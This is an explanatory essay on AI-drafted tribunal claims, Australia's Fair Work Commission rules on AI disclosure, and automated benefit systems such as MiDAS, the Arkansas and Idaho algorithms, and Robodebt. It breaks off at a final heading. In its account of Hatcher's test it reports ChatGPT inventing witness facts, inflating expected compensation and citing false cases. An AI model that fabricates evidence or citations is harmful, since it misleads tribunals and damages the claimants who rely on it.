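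Employment tribunal claims have also risen in Britain, where judges have described the evidence of AI's role as anecdotal. Some of the Australian evidence is also anecdotal, such as one employer blaming AI for a nearly tenfold rise in contested dismissals. Hatcher's broader case is stronger, and AI has probably caused a large part of the Australian increase. It may well be the main cause, but other explanations are also reasonable. If other causes matter too, rules about AI alone will not bring the number of claims back down.

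### Two workers who used AI

Branden Deysel used ChatGPT to draft and file a general protections claim against his former employer, Electra Lift Co., at Australia's Fair Work Commission. Workers have 21 days after a dismissal to bring this kind of claim, and Deysel was about two and a half years late. According to Shadow AI Watch, ChatGPT did not alert him to the deadline. The Commission rejected the claim after both it and the employer had spent time on the case.

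Gregory Baker did much better when he represented himself at the Fair Work Commission and used AI to help build his case. He lectured in a computing subject at Macquarie University in Sydney on a casual contract, and the university disputed his claim that he no longer met the legal definition of a casual employee. *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* (McNamara, 2026) describes him as the first person to get a judgment under the new laws on converting casual jobs.

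The law treats a worker as casual if there is no commitment to continuing and indefinite work. Baker's contract contained no such commitment, so he argued that one could arise from a shared understanding, shown by how both sides behaved. Commissioner Stephen Crawford accepted that the university could not easily stop offering Baker work, and that Baker could not easily refuse it, because students depended on their lecturer. Baker's regular pattern of work also helped his case.

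Two cases are too few to show that AI helps people with good claims and wastes everyone's time on bad ones. Baker was also not a typical claimant, since he taught computing and probably knew more than most people about what these tools get wrong. His dispute was unusual too. Nobody had litigated the point before, so he needed a close reading of the statute and a clear account of his own job more than he needed precedents. Deysel needed to know one date, which he could easily have learned from a chatbot or the Commission's form.

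### The three duties

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a Commission case has had three duties. Campbell (2026), in *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers*, sets them out:

- **Disclosure.** The document must state that the person used generative AI, and how.
- **Verification.** A person must check that every fact and piece of evidence exists, that every case and statute exists and supports the point, and that every quotation comes from its stated source. The document must declare that someone has done this. Asking a chatbot to check does not count.
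- **Witness evidence.** A witness statement must reflect the witness's own knowledge and own words, and the witness must declare it true to the best of their knowledge.

Someone who uses AI only to format a document or check its spelling and grammar has none of these duties. But translating, transcribing speech, organising facts and researching the law count as using AI, according to Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop*. Lawyers and other professional representatives, including human resources advisers who represent their own employer, must also add a link to every case they cite.

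If a party breaks the rules, the Commission can give the document less weight or ignore it, order the party to pay the other side's costs, or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving the Commission false information was already a crime, with a maximum sentence of 12 months in prison.

The Commission has tried not to discourage people from disclosing that they used AI. In its guidance, it promises that disclosure will not change how it assesses a document's merits, provided the person follows the rules. The research found that applicants were more willing to disclose if they thought nobody would hold it against them. Partly because of this finding, the Commission published practical advice on writing prompts alongside the rules, and not just warnings.

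The Fair Work Commission has no obvious way to catch people who wrongly tick "no" when asked whether they used generative AI, other than a Member's suspicion about their prose. Some may tick "no" in good faith. The draft in the Commission's *Guidance Note* (2026) excluded search engines that find existing content from its definition of generative AI. But search engines now often place a generated answer above the links, and many users would not think of reading that answer as using AI.

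By early December the rules had been in force for less than seven weeks. The Commission allows itself 12 weeks to issue a reserved decision, so the first rulings may show how strict its Members are, but not whether claims have become fewer or better. Members already had some power to act before October. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* compares Baker's win with the case of another worker, whose use of AI led to a costs order for A$1,230.

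### False law

Suppose Denise has a chatbot write her unemployment appeal, and the letter cites a decision that does not exist. This is the easiest problem to catch, because the referee can search for the case without knowing anything about Denise. A duty to verify citations suits this problem well, and links to the cited decisions make the check faster. The Commission considered requiring links from everyone, but worried that people without lawyers would struggle to add them.

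The Australian rules require checking both that a case exists and what it decided. The second check is harder because it means reading a judgment, which many claimants cannot do reliably. Denise could make the declaration honestly and still be wrong about what a case decided.

A British count has reached 100 cases of suspected or confirmed false citations. That is enough to show a recurring problem, but not how common it is. Suspected cases may turn out to be ordinary mistakes, and the count leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. It also leaves out cases in which people used AI and cited the law correctly, which would be needed to calculate a rate.

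A false citation is weak evidence of whether the claimant deserves to win. The referee could reject Denise's invented precedent and still find that she left work to look after her mother. Dismissing her whole appeal because of the citation would punish carelessness by denying her a benefit she might be entitled to. When a claimant has no lawyer, ignoring the citation would usually be enough, and tribunals could reserve costs orders for people who cite false cases again or refuse to correct the error.

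### False facts

Hatcher tested this problem himself by telling ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and giving it a few basic facts. In less than ten minutes he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story". ChatGPT also suggested that he could realistically expect A$15,000 to A$40,000 in compensation.

In Denise's letter, the chatbot might add that her manager agreed to keep her job open. The referee can't check that in a database, but Denise would know whether it happened. The duty to check is therefore useful if she is honest and would otherwise have sent the letter without reading it closely. But she may be tired, worried about money and pleased with how convincing the letter sounds, and so might let the claim stand even if it is false.

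Disclosing AI use adds very little here. A declaration that AI helped write the letter doesn't show the referee which sentence the AI made up, and a claimant who wants to lie can sign one as easily as anyone else. The referee still has to ask what the manager said, when, and who else heard it. Because inventing a detailed and consistent story now takes almost no effort, adjudicators should treat detail in a written statement as weaker evidence of truth than they used to.

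### True testimony in a machine's words

An accurate AI-written statement can also cause trouble. Denise might type "told Rob mum was bad and I couldn't do nights any more", and a chatbot could turn this into "I notified my supervisor of my mother's deteriorating health and my resulting unavailability". The second version is true but omits Rob's name and the night shifts, the two details the referee could have asked about. It also makes Denise sound as if she knows the procedure for giving notice, which might count against her if she didn't follow it.

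Adjudicators often use a witness's wording to judge whether to believe them, and AI makes this less reliable. The Commission's conciliators, who try to settle disputes before a hearing, described applicants who came back from a break speaking noticeably more professionally, and suspected that they were consulting a chatbot. Even if the conciliators were right, getting help with wording is not dishonest. Lawyers have long drafted statements for their clients in language that few of those clients would use themselves.

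The "own words" duty addresses this more directly than disclosure does. The March draft required only that a statement be true and based on the witness's own knowledge, and the final version added that it be in the witness's own words. This could be hard on the people who most need help. A witness who writes poor English and has AI translate a statement must disclose the use of AI, and the English words are plainly not the witness's own.

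In *AA v Secretary of State*, a British immigration tribunal dealt with a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated. Disclosing the use of AI helps in such a case because the tribunal then knows to look for the original. A qualified translator can compare the two, and an interpreter can put questions to the witness at a hearing. Ignoring the letter simply because a machine translated it would exclude evidence that might be true, but accepting the English without the original would be just as unwise, because a fluent translation can contain errors that someone who reads only English won't notice.

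### What checking a document cannot fix

Deysel's problem was different, because the chatbot had left out a deadline rather than invented a case or a fact. A rule about checking what a document contains is badly suited to finding omissions. The Commission now lets a Member dismiss a late application without first asking the employer to respond, which deals with such claims more directly. Asking for the dismissal date at the start of the form and warning about the 21-day deadline might prevent some late claims.

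Length is another difficulty. The British Employment Appeal Tribunal had to deal with a skeleton argument, which is supposed to be an outline of a party's case, that was 132,000 words long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take almost nine hours, even if every citation were correct. The other side has to read it too, and may be paying a lawyer by the hour. A page limit, if enforced, would reduce this burden more than any declaration would.

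Hall & Wilcox similarly criticise the Australian rules for applying only after someone has decided to make a claim. According to the Commission's own research, AI has most of its influence before that decision. The researchers suggested that the Commission consider stricter eligibility questions and perhaps its own chatbot.

### Access to justice

Some people who never used to complain had good claims but did not know it or could not face the forms, so not every additional claim is a burden. Hatcher has acknowledged that a tool that explains the process and identifies a remedy is, on balance, good for a worker with a legitimate claim. The Law Council of Australia's *Guidance Note* (2026), a submission on the draft rules, also accepts that AI could improve access to justice. A free chatbot reduces the disadvantage faced by people who struggle to write, which concerned the Supreme Court in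 *Goldberg*.

AI helps people only partly, and how much depends on how they use it. The Commission's researchers describe a range of users, from people who check the output against other sources and ask the chatbot to argue against them, to people who accept its confident answers. The latter are more likely to bring weak claims and expect large settlements. The careful users probably include many people who would have coped without AI.

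Lodgement figures cannot show whether hopeless cases or real grievances are growing faster. Outcomes would be more informative, because the share of applicants who win or settle should fall if AI mainly brought in hopeless cases and hold up if it mainly helped people with real grievances. A settlement does not necessarily mean the claim was strong, though, since an employer may pay a small sum to end a weak claim when defending it would cost more.

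Delay affects good claims as well as bad ones. At the end of January 2026, Commission Members had 45% more cases on hand than a year earlier. Someone who was unfairly dismissed has to wait behind all of them, and may be less able to afford the wait than the employer.

The Commission has asked the government for wider powers to decide cases on paper and to dismiss claims with no reasonable prospect of success. This would save time, but it would also make the written application matter more just as applications have become a poorer guide to the people who file them. For example, a chatbot filling in the form for a worker with a sound claim might pad it with irrelevant law and leave out the one conversation that matters. A Member who reads only the form could reasonably think the claim hopeless, while a ten-minute phone call might bring that conversation out. The Commission is already piloting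 a similar approach, in which staff aim to contact both sides of suitable general protections disputes within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response. Early results suggest that many of these cases can finish quickly.

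## What must a notice say before a claimant can use it?

A chatbot can help Denise write her appeal, but if the notice leaves out the agency's reasons, the chatbot can't supply them. Three U.S. states that used software to cut or reclaim benefits failed to explain their decisions adequately. Michigan accused people of fraud without telling them what they had supposedly lied about. Arkansas cut home care using a method its own officials could not explain, and Idaho kept its method secret.

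### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020) calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed decision trees that the agency had written, in these steps:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the claimant's own reports, and flagged any mismatch. According to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling, it found fraud if someone had earned income in a quarter but reported none for any week of it. A person who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported nothing in March could trip this rule.
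2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, online or by post.
3. She had 10 days to reply online, or 14 on paper.
4. If she did not reply, the result was a finding of fraud. Some answers led to the same finding, even if she also stated that she had not meant to mislead anyone. MiDAS had no way to judge intent.
5. It demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
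6. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a further demand with interest. It then intercepted her tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Staff could carry out most of these steps themselves, but they used the same decision trees.

The questionnaire mentioned a "question of eligibility" and included a warning that the agency would decide on "available information" if the claimant did not reply. It did not explain what that information was, or that silence meant a finding of fraud. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to make clear in the title that the form was about fraud, explain what the employer had reported and state how much the claimant might owe. The agency's new form did none of this, and it also left out the facts and the warning about silence that the old form had contained. But CSG had also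 suggested removing some of the answers that cleared people, such as that the overpayment was a mistake.

### Where the notices went

Many of the people accused of fraud through MiDAS had stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to look for messages from the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013 and chose email alerts. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, ten months after her benefits ended, and the finding of fraud followed a year later. The agency sought $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of its emails and ignored letters in her account because she was no longer claiming.

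Kristen Mendyk had chosen to receive notices by post. The agency wrote to her old address, where her ex-husband lived, and later took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Several letters came back marked undeliverable. After one of Michelle Davison's notices came back, she phoned to update her address and gave the details of a homeless shelter that was helping her. About two weeks later, the agency sent a finding of fraud to the shelter.

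Claimants had to keep their addresses current, and Mendyk accepted that she had not. But an agency that gets its letter back knows that the claimant has not read it, so it has no basis for treating her silence as an admission.

### A fraud notice without the fraud

Lillian Scott's case shows that a notice can arrive and still be useless. On 9 May 2014 the agency issued her six documents under four case numbers. She denied receiving them, but the courts accepted a finding that she had. One document read, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits", but did not identify the actions.

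The agency argued that the claimant could work out the accusation from another notice, which stated that she had quit her job at a named company on 30 May 2013 for personal reasons. The Michigan Court of Appeals disagreed in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023). The two notices had different case numbers and cited different sections of the law, and the one about her job did not accuse her of lying about why she left.

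The judges also applied the three *Mathews* factors. Scott faced heavy penalties, and MiDAS was often wrong. Adding the reason would have burdened the agency very little, since it had already printed the facts in the other notice. The court considered that other notice adequate to explain why she had lost her benefits. That notice gave the employer, the date and the reason in two sentences, so the legal standard is not especially demanding.

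Scott had asked the court to cancel the fraud finding, but the court instead gave her 30 days to challenge it. By then, nine years had passed since the agency issued the finding, and the agency had taken her tax refunds and part of her wages.

### What was 93% wrong?

MiDAS is known for a 93% error rate, but sources apply that figure to different totals. The Michigan Court of Appeals quotes a 2019 opinion in which the Sixth Circuit said that Michigan's Auditor General had reviewed "over 22,000" fraud determinations and that 93% did not involve fraud. Ho and colleagues apply the 93% to nearly 40,000 people the system accused. The first total gives about 20,500 false accusations and the second about 37,000.

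The smaller total is safer to use because it counts only the determinations the review covered, and the error rate among the rest could have been higher or lower. The Sixth Circuit was also deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead, a stage at which courts assume the claimants' allegations are true, and the trial judge still called the figure "alleged" in 2021.

The 93% figure is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims that MiDAS misjudged. People wrongly accused of fraud could still owe money. Mendyk, for example, maintained that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake, in which case she could owe some money back without having committed fraud. The fraud finding led to $22,702 in penalties on her $9,355 overpayment.

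### Bauserman and Cahoo

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month the US Department of Labor told it that every fraud finding required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. A settlement in another case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, required the state to suspend collection and review the findings. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on a mismatch identified by a computer.

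Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in 2015. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes two rulings by the state's Supreme Court. In 2019 the court held that the suit was filed in time only for people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded anyone it had started collecting from in the system's first 17 months. In July 2022 the court allowed the remaining claimants to seek damages, and the state settled that October.

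Cahoo and four others sued agency officials and the companies that had helped build MiDAS. In a later opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (March 2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the questionnaires and fraud notices were clearly inadequate. But the judge would not rule in the claimants' favour without a trial, because it was unclear whether they had read the notices. Someone had opened Cahoo's account 22 times in the year before the fraud finding, and she could not remember reading the questionnaire. A claimant who never read a notice cannot easily prove that its wording harmed her.

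Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to go before a jury.

### Arkansas: care hours nobody could explain

ARChoices, an Arkansas Medicaid programme, pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people to wash, dress and eat at home. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients, explains how the state decided each person's hours of help. Until 2013 a nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and set the hours. The state then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still set the hours. From January 2016 the nurse only asked the questions, and an algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

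Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and a feeding tube, and could not leave her bed. The new system cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of participants, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* misreports this as nearly half of all the state's Medicaid recipients, a far larger group.

The size of a typical cut is unclear. Most of Legal Aid's clients had lost 20% to 60% of their hours, but people with severe cuts are the most likely to call a lawyer. Some recipients gained hours, and the state published no averages.

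The state's notices did not give the specific reasons for a cut, so recipients did not know what they had to prove to keep their hours. Staff could not have told them much more. According to Legal Aid, which represented Jacobs, the programme's director testified that he could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. The department also admitted that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours.

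The error in Jacobs's case came out at a three-day federal trial in October 2016. Legal Aid of Arkansas's *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithms, found that the state's software had put her in a less severe category than it should have. Very few claimants can bring an algorithm's inventor to their hearing. Her lawyers later sought payment for roughly 760 hours of work.

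A good notice would expose some errors much more easily. The Regulatory Review describes an amputee whose care the algorithm reduced because the person had no "foot problems". Anyone who saw that answer in a letter would have noticed the mistake. The error in Jacobs's case was harder to see because it was in how the software used the answers. To find it, someone had to know which group those answers should have put Jacobs in.

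### What the two Ledgerwood courts decided

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D.P. Marshall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice but rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules clear enough for a person to know what qualifies. He ordered the state to restore her hours until it explained the cut in writing, but he left the algorithm in place. When he awarded legal fees in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), after Jacobs had died, Marshall called the standards claim "the core of the case", though he added that he had required "a substantial renovation and expansion of the notice".

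Seven other recipients sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%. Their case concerned a different kind of notice, the one that tells the public about a proposed rule. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours and held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, the trial judge found in May 2018 that the department had not properly described the new method when it adopted the rule, and barred it from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it adopted the rule correctly.

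The department had to stop using the algorithm across the state because the public notice was defective. The defect in the letter led only to an explanation for Jacobs, although the department promised at the federal trial to fix its letters for everyone.

### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities an individual budget for support at home. A formula calculated each budget from an assessment of the person's needs. When the state cut budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* says the state refused to disclose the formula because it was a "trade secret".

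An agency must give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense", according to the Ninth Circuit's test in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), as quoted by Courthouse News Service. The ACLU represented about 4,000 people in the class action. A federal judge blocked cuts to their budgets until the state had a proper notice and let them copy the documents behind those budgets, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order against the cuts. The judge rejected the state's new form of notice because it still did not explain the reductions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016).

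This is a good practical standard because it is based on what the claimant can do with the notice. A person could understand every word of "your budget is now $38,000" and still be unable to respond, because the sentence gives no reason for the amount.

Once the claimants' lawyers had the formula and its data, they hired experts to examine them. In March 2016 the court held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process, and ordered regular testing and updates, and better data. One of the lawyers told the ACLU that the formula was producing arbitrary results for a large number of people. No individual recipient could have discovered this from a letter, however clear, because it only became visible when someone compared many budgets.

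Under a settlement that year, the state agreed to write clearer notices and let each person copy the full scored assessment, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The dispute over secrecy resumed when Idaho considered a replacement assessment whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. A magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that this ban was unconstitutional, the ACLU of Idaho reports. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page says that the state still has no fair system to replace the formula and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

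In 2018, a federal judge who had blocked West Virginia's old budget system let the state introduce a new one for the people who had sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. The new system set individual budgets by transparent standards and gave people a way to challenge mistakes.

### Eight parts of a usable notice

| Part | What the agency should do | What the claimant can do with it |
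| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | Use a route the person still uses, copy in anyone she has named to help, and try again if the notice comes back | Find out in time |
| Facts | List the facts that led to the decision, with dates and sources | Correct a wrong one |
| Rule | State it in plain words and give the section number | Check whether it applies to her |
| Calculation | Show how the facts and the rule produced the result, and what changed since last time | Find the step that went wrong |
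| Software | Explain what the software did and what a person did | Know whom to ask, and about what |
| Deadline | Give a calendar date and explain when the agency accepts late appeals | Appeal in time, or explain why she could not |
| Help | Name a free adviser and explain how to get the full file | Get advice before the deadline |
| Continuing benefits | Tell her whether payments or care go on during an appeal, how to ask for this, and what she may have to repay | Decide whether she can afford to appeal |

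The courts in these cases mostly required notices to give the facts and the reasons. None treated a statement about software as the main requirement, and on its own it would have helped very little. If Scott had been told that a computer had accused her, she would still have had to guess what she was accused of doing. The statement is more useful in a case like Jacobs's, because a family that knows the nurse did not choose the hours can stop arguing with the nurse and ask how the answers were converted into a number of hours.

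A notice needs to state both the deadline for appealing and the grounds for appealing late. MiDAS notices gave a 30-day limit but did not mention that claimants with a good reason could appeal late, and many people learned about their debts only after the 30 days had passed.

People who want to keep their benefits during an appeal often face a separate, shorter deadline. Arkansas recipients had 30 days to appeal, but only 10 days from getting the notice if they wanted to keep their hours of care until the hearing. If they then lost, they would owe the state for the extra care. Someone whose notice mentions only the 30 days could lose weeks of help with eating and washing.

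Even a perfect notice does not ensure that an agency will honor the rights it describes. Three Arkansas recipients promptly appealed and asked to keep their care, but the department cut it anyway, leaving them without care for several months. Each received $120,000 in a settlement, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### One cut, two notices

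Suppose that Denise's mother, Ruth, receives 32 hours of home care a week from an invented state programme. After a new assessment, the agency cuts this to 24. It might send her this:

> **Notice of Action**
>
> Your recent assessment shows that you qualify for 24 hours of home care a week. This change takes effect on 1 June. See Home Care Manual, section 14.3. You have 30 days to request a hearing.

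Or it could send this:

> **We plan to cut your home care from 32 to 24 hours a week on 1 June**
>
> We posted this notice on 4 May to Ruth Kowal, with a copy to Denise Kowal, the contact you gave us.
>
> **Why we plan to cut your hours**
>
> On 20 April, nurse Ana Ruiz recorded that you can get on and off the toilet if someone watches you. Last year's nurse recorded that you needed a great deal of physical help. Your other scores are the same.
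>
> **How we worked out your hours**
>
> We score four activities from 0 (no help) to 6 (total help).
>
> | Activity | Last year | Now |
> |---|---|---|
> | Moving in bed | 4 | 4 |
> | Getting on and off the toilet | 5 | **2** |
> | Using the toilet | 5 | 5 |
> | Eating | 2 | 2 |
> | Total | 16 | 13 |
>
> Under section 14.3 of the Home Care Manual, 15 to 18 points gives 32 hours and 11 to 14 points gives 24. If your score for getting on and off the toilet were 4 or more, you would keep 32 hours.
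>
> **Who decided**
>
> The nurse chose the scores. Software added them up and set the hours.
>
> **If you disagree**
>
> You can appeal by calling 555-0117 or writing to us by **3 June**. If you appeal by **18 May** and tell us you want to keep 32 hours, you can keep them until your hearing. If you lose, we may ask you to repay the cost of the extra hours. We accept late appeals if you had a good reason, such as a hospital stay. We will send you your full assessment if you ask.
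>
> **Free help**
>
> You can get free help from County Legal Aid on 555-0142.

The first notice is short, accurate and easy to read, but Denise can only use it to write that her mother is very ill and needs more care, which the agency probably knows already. With the second notice, she can ask the aide who lifts Ruth every morning to write down what happens. She might also remember that Ruth, embarrassed by the nurse's question, said she could manage.

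The line about a score of 4 shows her which correction would change the result, as the right to test that Stewart proposes would.

She cannot learn from either notice whether 24 hours is enough for someone with 13 points. The agency has to show that with evidence about many people, and Arkansas had lost that evidence.

### Do fuller notices confuse people?

The second notice is several times longer than the first, and some people will give up when they see arithmetic. Agencies can reasonably worry about this. But Michigan's claimants received too much paper without enough information. Scott received six documents and still could not find the accusation, and the judges thought the number of documents made things worse. Arkansas later sent an 18-page assessment report with each notice. The report is useful to a lawyer who wants to check the nurse's answers, but a family needs someone to point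 out the answer that matters.

Michigan's officials argued that their forms must have been clear, since the claimants had testified that nothing in them was confusing. The trial judge replied that the claimants had understood the words but not why the agency suspected them. Readability tests could easily miss this problem, because a vague sentence is often simpler than a specific one.

The best compromise is probably a single document with the change, the reason and the deadline at the top and the calculation below. Some people will need more than that. Jacobs could not have used any letter, and her son acted for her, so sending a copy to a relative or other helper can matter more than editing the notice again.

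### Do they expose fraud controls?

In most benefit cases, a detailed notice reveals little that would help people avoid detection, though agencies may fear otherwise. If Michigan had written "your employer reported $600 in wages for the week of 8 March, and you reported none", a person who had hidden a job would have learned little, because she already knew about the job. An honest person could have answered that the money was late pay for February. The agency would not have had to reveal which other mismatches it looked for or how large they had to be.

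The objection is stronger when an agency suspects identity theft. Telling a criminal gang that 40 applications came from the same device would help it avoid detection next time. The agency could still tell the applicant that it doubts her identity and ask for proof, which an honest person can supply without knowing about the device.

An agency that relies on a machine learning score may have no single fact to put in the notice. In that case, it should find one before accusing anybody.

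### Do people respond to clearer notices?

None of these lawsuits measured whether a notice's wording affects how many claimants reply. Michigan replaced one fraud questionnaire with another, but the *Cahoo* rulings do not compare how many people answered each version. CSG's warning that claimants might think a reply was voluntary is plausible, but it was a consultant's judgement and was not tested. Cahoo logged in 22 times without replying, so logging in does not guarantee a response, but this does not establish whether she would have answered a message with "fraud" in the title.

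The main reasons to write clearer notices are therefore that they are fairer and cost little. An agency that sends thousands of similar letters could test the effect by choosing at random who gets which version. It should count corrected decisions as well as replies, because a frightening letter might make people reply quickly and pay money they do not owe.

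## Why did appeals not stop the largest automated errors?

A clear notice helps a claimant appeal, but winning usually corrects only her own case. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. Its debt letters told them they could ask for a review. The tribunal that heard the appeals rejected the scheme's method hundreds of times, but the government kept using it on everyone else for years.

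### How averaging invented a debt

Australian law sets many benefits fortnight by fortnight. Recipients report each fortnight's earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays them, and it adjusts the payment. Employers separately report each person's total pay over a longer period to the tax office. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink.

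Mia Tran, an invented café worker, earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claimed no benefits. The café then closed, and she spent the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings, which she reported correctly. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year but not when she earned it. Assume that every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight takes 50 cents off her benefit. (The real rules are more complicated.)

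| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia's real earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | None | Full rate |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$200 |

The imaginary A$500 is A$400 above the limit, and half of that is A$200. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$2,600, though Mia owes nothing. The department also assumed that the recipient was to blame and added a 10% "recovery fee", according to Justice Kyrou's 2024 speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The fee would bring Mia's bill to A$2,860.

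Her tax record is correct, so checking the data for mistakes would not have helped. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people with casual or interrupted work, and many people claim benefits because their work is like that.

When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), he said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals include some people who did owe money, as checks of their payslips showed, and do not separate them from people like Mia. The class action also included about 202,000 people who got nothing from that settlement, mostly because the government had worked out their debts from their own payslips and bank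 statements. The scheme therefore found real overpayments as well as producing false ones, which probably made it easier for officials to believe that it worked.

### Who had to prove what

The department had matched its records against tax data before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer took the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked both the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt replaced this with letters:

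1. The first letter told the recipient that her tax information differed from what she had reported, and gave her a date by which to confirm or update it.
2. If she did not reply, or sent too little, the system assumed that her reports were false and that she had earned the money in equal amounts.
3. A second letter told her what she owed.
4. If she did not pay, the government could take the money from her benefits, tax refund or bank account.

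The party with the burden of proof loses when there is not enough evidence. Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it. Mia would have to show that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps several years earlier. Payslips from the first half of the year would be enough, because they would account for the whole A$13,000, but her employer has gone out of business. Murphy noted that people often had great difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from so long ago.

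The department could reasonably argue that it asked Mia because she knows more about her earnings than anyone else, but if she does not answer, it still doesn't know which weeks she worked. Michigan's MiDAS also wrongly treated silence as evidence, in its case of fraud. The Australian department had legal powers to get information from employers, but its officers stopped using them.

### The tribunal rulings

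People could challenge a Robodebt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed federal decisions afresh. Its first tier heard social security cases in private, usually with only the recipient there, and did not publish its decisions. Whoever lost could ask for a second review, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Kyrou, who was the AAT's president, summarised its findings on the tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned averaging as evidence of a debt in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114. It therefore questioned the method in 79% of these decisions. This is not the success rate for all Robodebt appeals, because the tribunal could decide a case on other grounds.

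Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years, made one of the clearest rulings in March 2017. He first put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He also found that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, according to The New Daily (2023).

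The department's lawyers decided that there were no grounds to challenge this ruling or the other first-tier decisions they reviewed, and the department never asked for a second review of any of them. Carney told the royal commission that this was unusual, because the department generally "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake. In May 2018, one recommendation against a challenge gave a more revealing reason, that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

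A recipient who won had no reason to appeal, so only the department could take these rulings to a tier that published its decisions, and then to a court. Because it did not appeal, the next recipient could not read Carney's reasons, and neither could the next tribunal member unless a colleague mentioned them. The government requires the department to behave as a "model litigant", so the department should have told the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not.

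The rulings did not circulate widely within the department either. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary about the adverse decisions, although the secretary was legally required to consider relevant ones.

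The department's excuse was that tribunal members disagreed with one another. This was partly reasonable, because one member's decision did not bind the others, and more than a hundred decisions had gone the department's way. But an agency that thinks a tribunal has got the law wrong can ask a court to decide. Murphy counted about 29 decisions against averaging by the end of May 2017, and wrote that the government could have prevented much of the hardship by following them or appealing.

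In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had also advised it that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026) includes the royal commission's account of this.

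### How Amato and the class action ended it

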